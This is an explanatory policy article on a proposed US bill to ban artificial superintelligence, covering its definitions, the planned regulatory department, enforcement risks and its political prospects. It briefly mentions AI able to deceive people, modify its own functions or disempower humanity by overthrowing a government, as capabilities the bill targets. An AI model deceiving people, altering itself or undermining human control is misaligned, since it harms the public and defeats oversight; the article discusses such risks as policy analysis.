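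The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would extend to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

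Sanders and Casar's early summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, comes unusually close to naming AI-enabled power concentration. Its definition of superintelligence covers any system capable of disempowering humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This test concerns what a system can do, so it would apply even to one that obeyed its owner perfectly, whether that owner was misguided or planning a coup.

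A ban on superintelligence appeals to people worried about exclusive access because it would stop anyone from monopolising the technology. It would also remove a powerful incentive to race. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If leaders believe that, each has a reason to seek control of the technology before someone else does.

A ban would be hard to design, though. The summary's other test covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people. The test might therefore cover a model already on sale. "Undermining" the government is also vague enough that a hostile official could apply the term to AI that helps journalists investigate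 corruption.

Enforcement would concentrate some power too. The new department would be part of the president's cabinet. It would decide which models to allow and would supervise the destruction of prohibited ones. A president could use it to favour friendly companies, or to shelter a secret government project while shutting down its competitors. The bill's summary applies the ban to any "person or entity" but doesn't specify whether that includes the armed forces. Other countries might also keep developing prohibited models, although the bill would make an international ban American policy.

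The politics are difficult even among people who want stricter rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

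Even an effective ban on superintelligence would not deal with AI that already exists. A president doesn't need superintelligence to monitor officials, choose which charities to audit or track protesters. Legislators could support a ban as protection against the most extreme outcomes, but they would still need rules on who can give orders to a government's ordinary AI.
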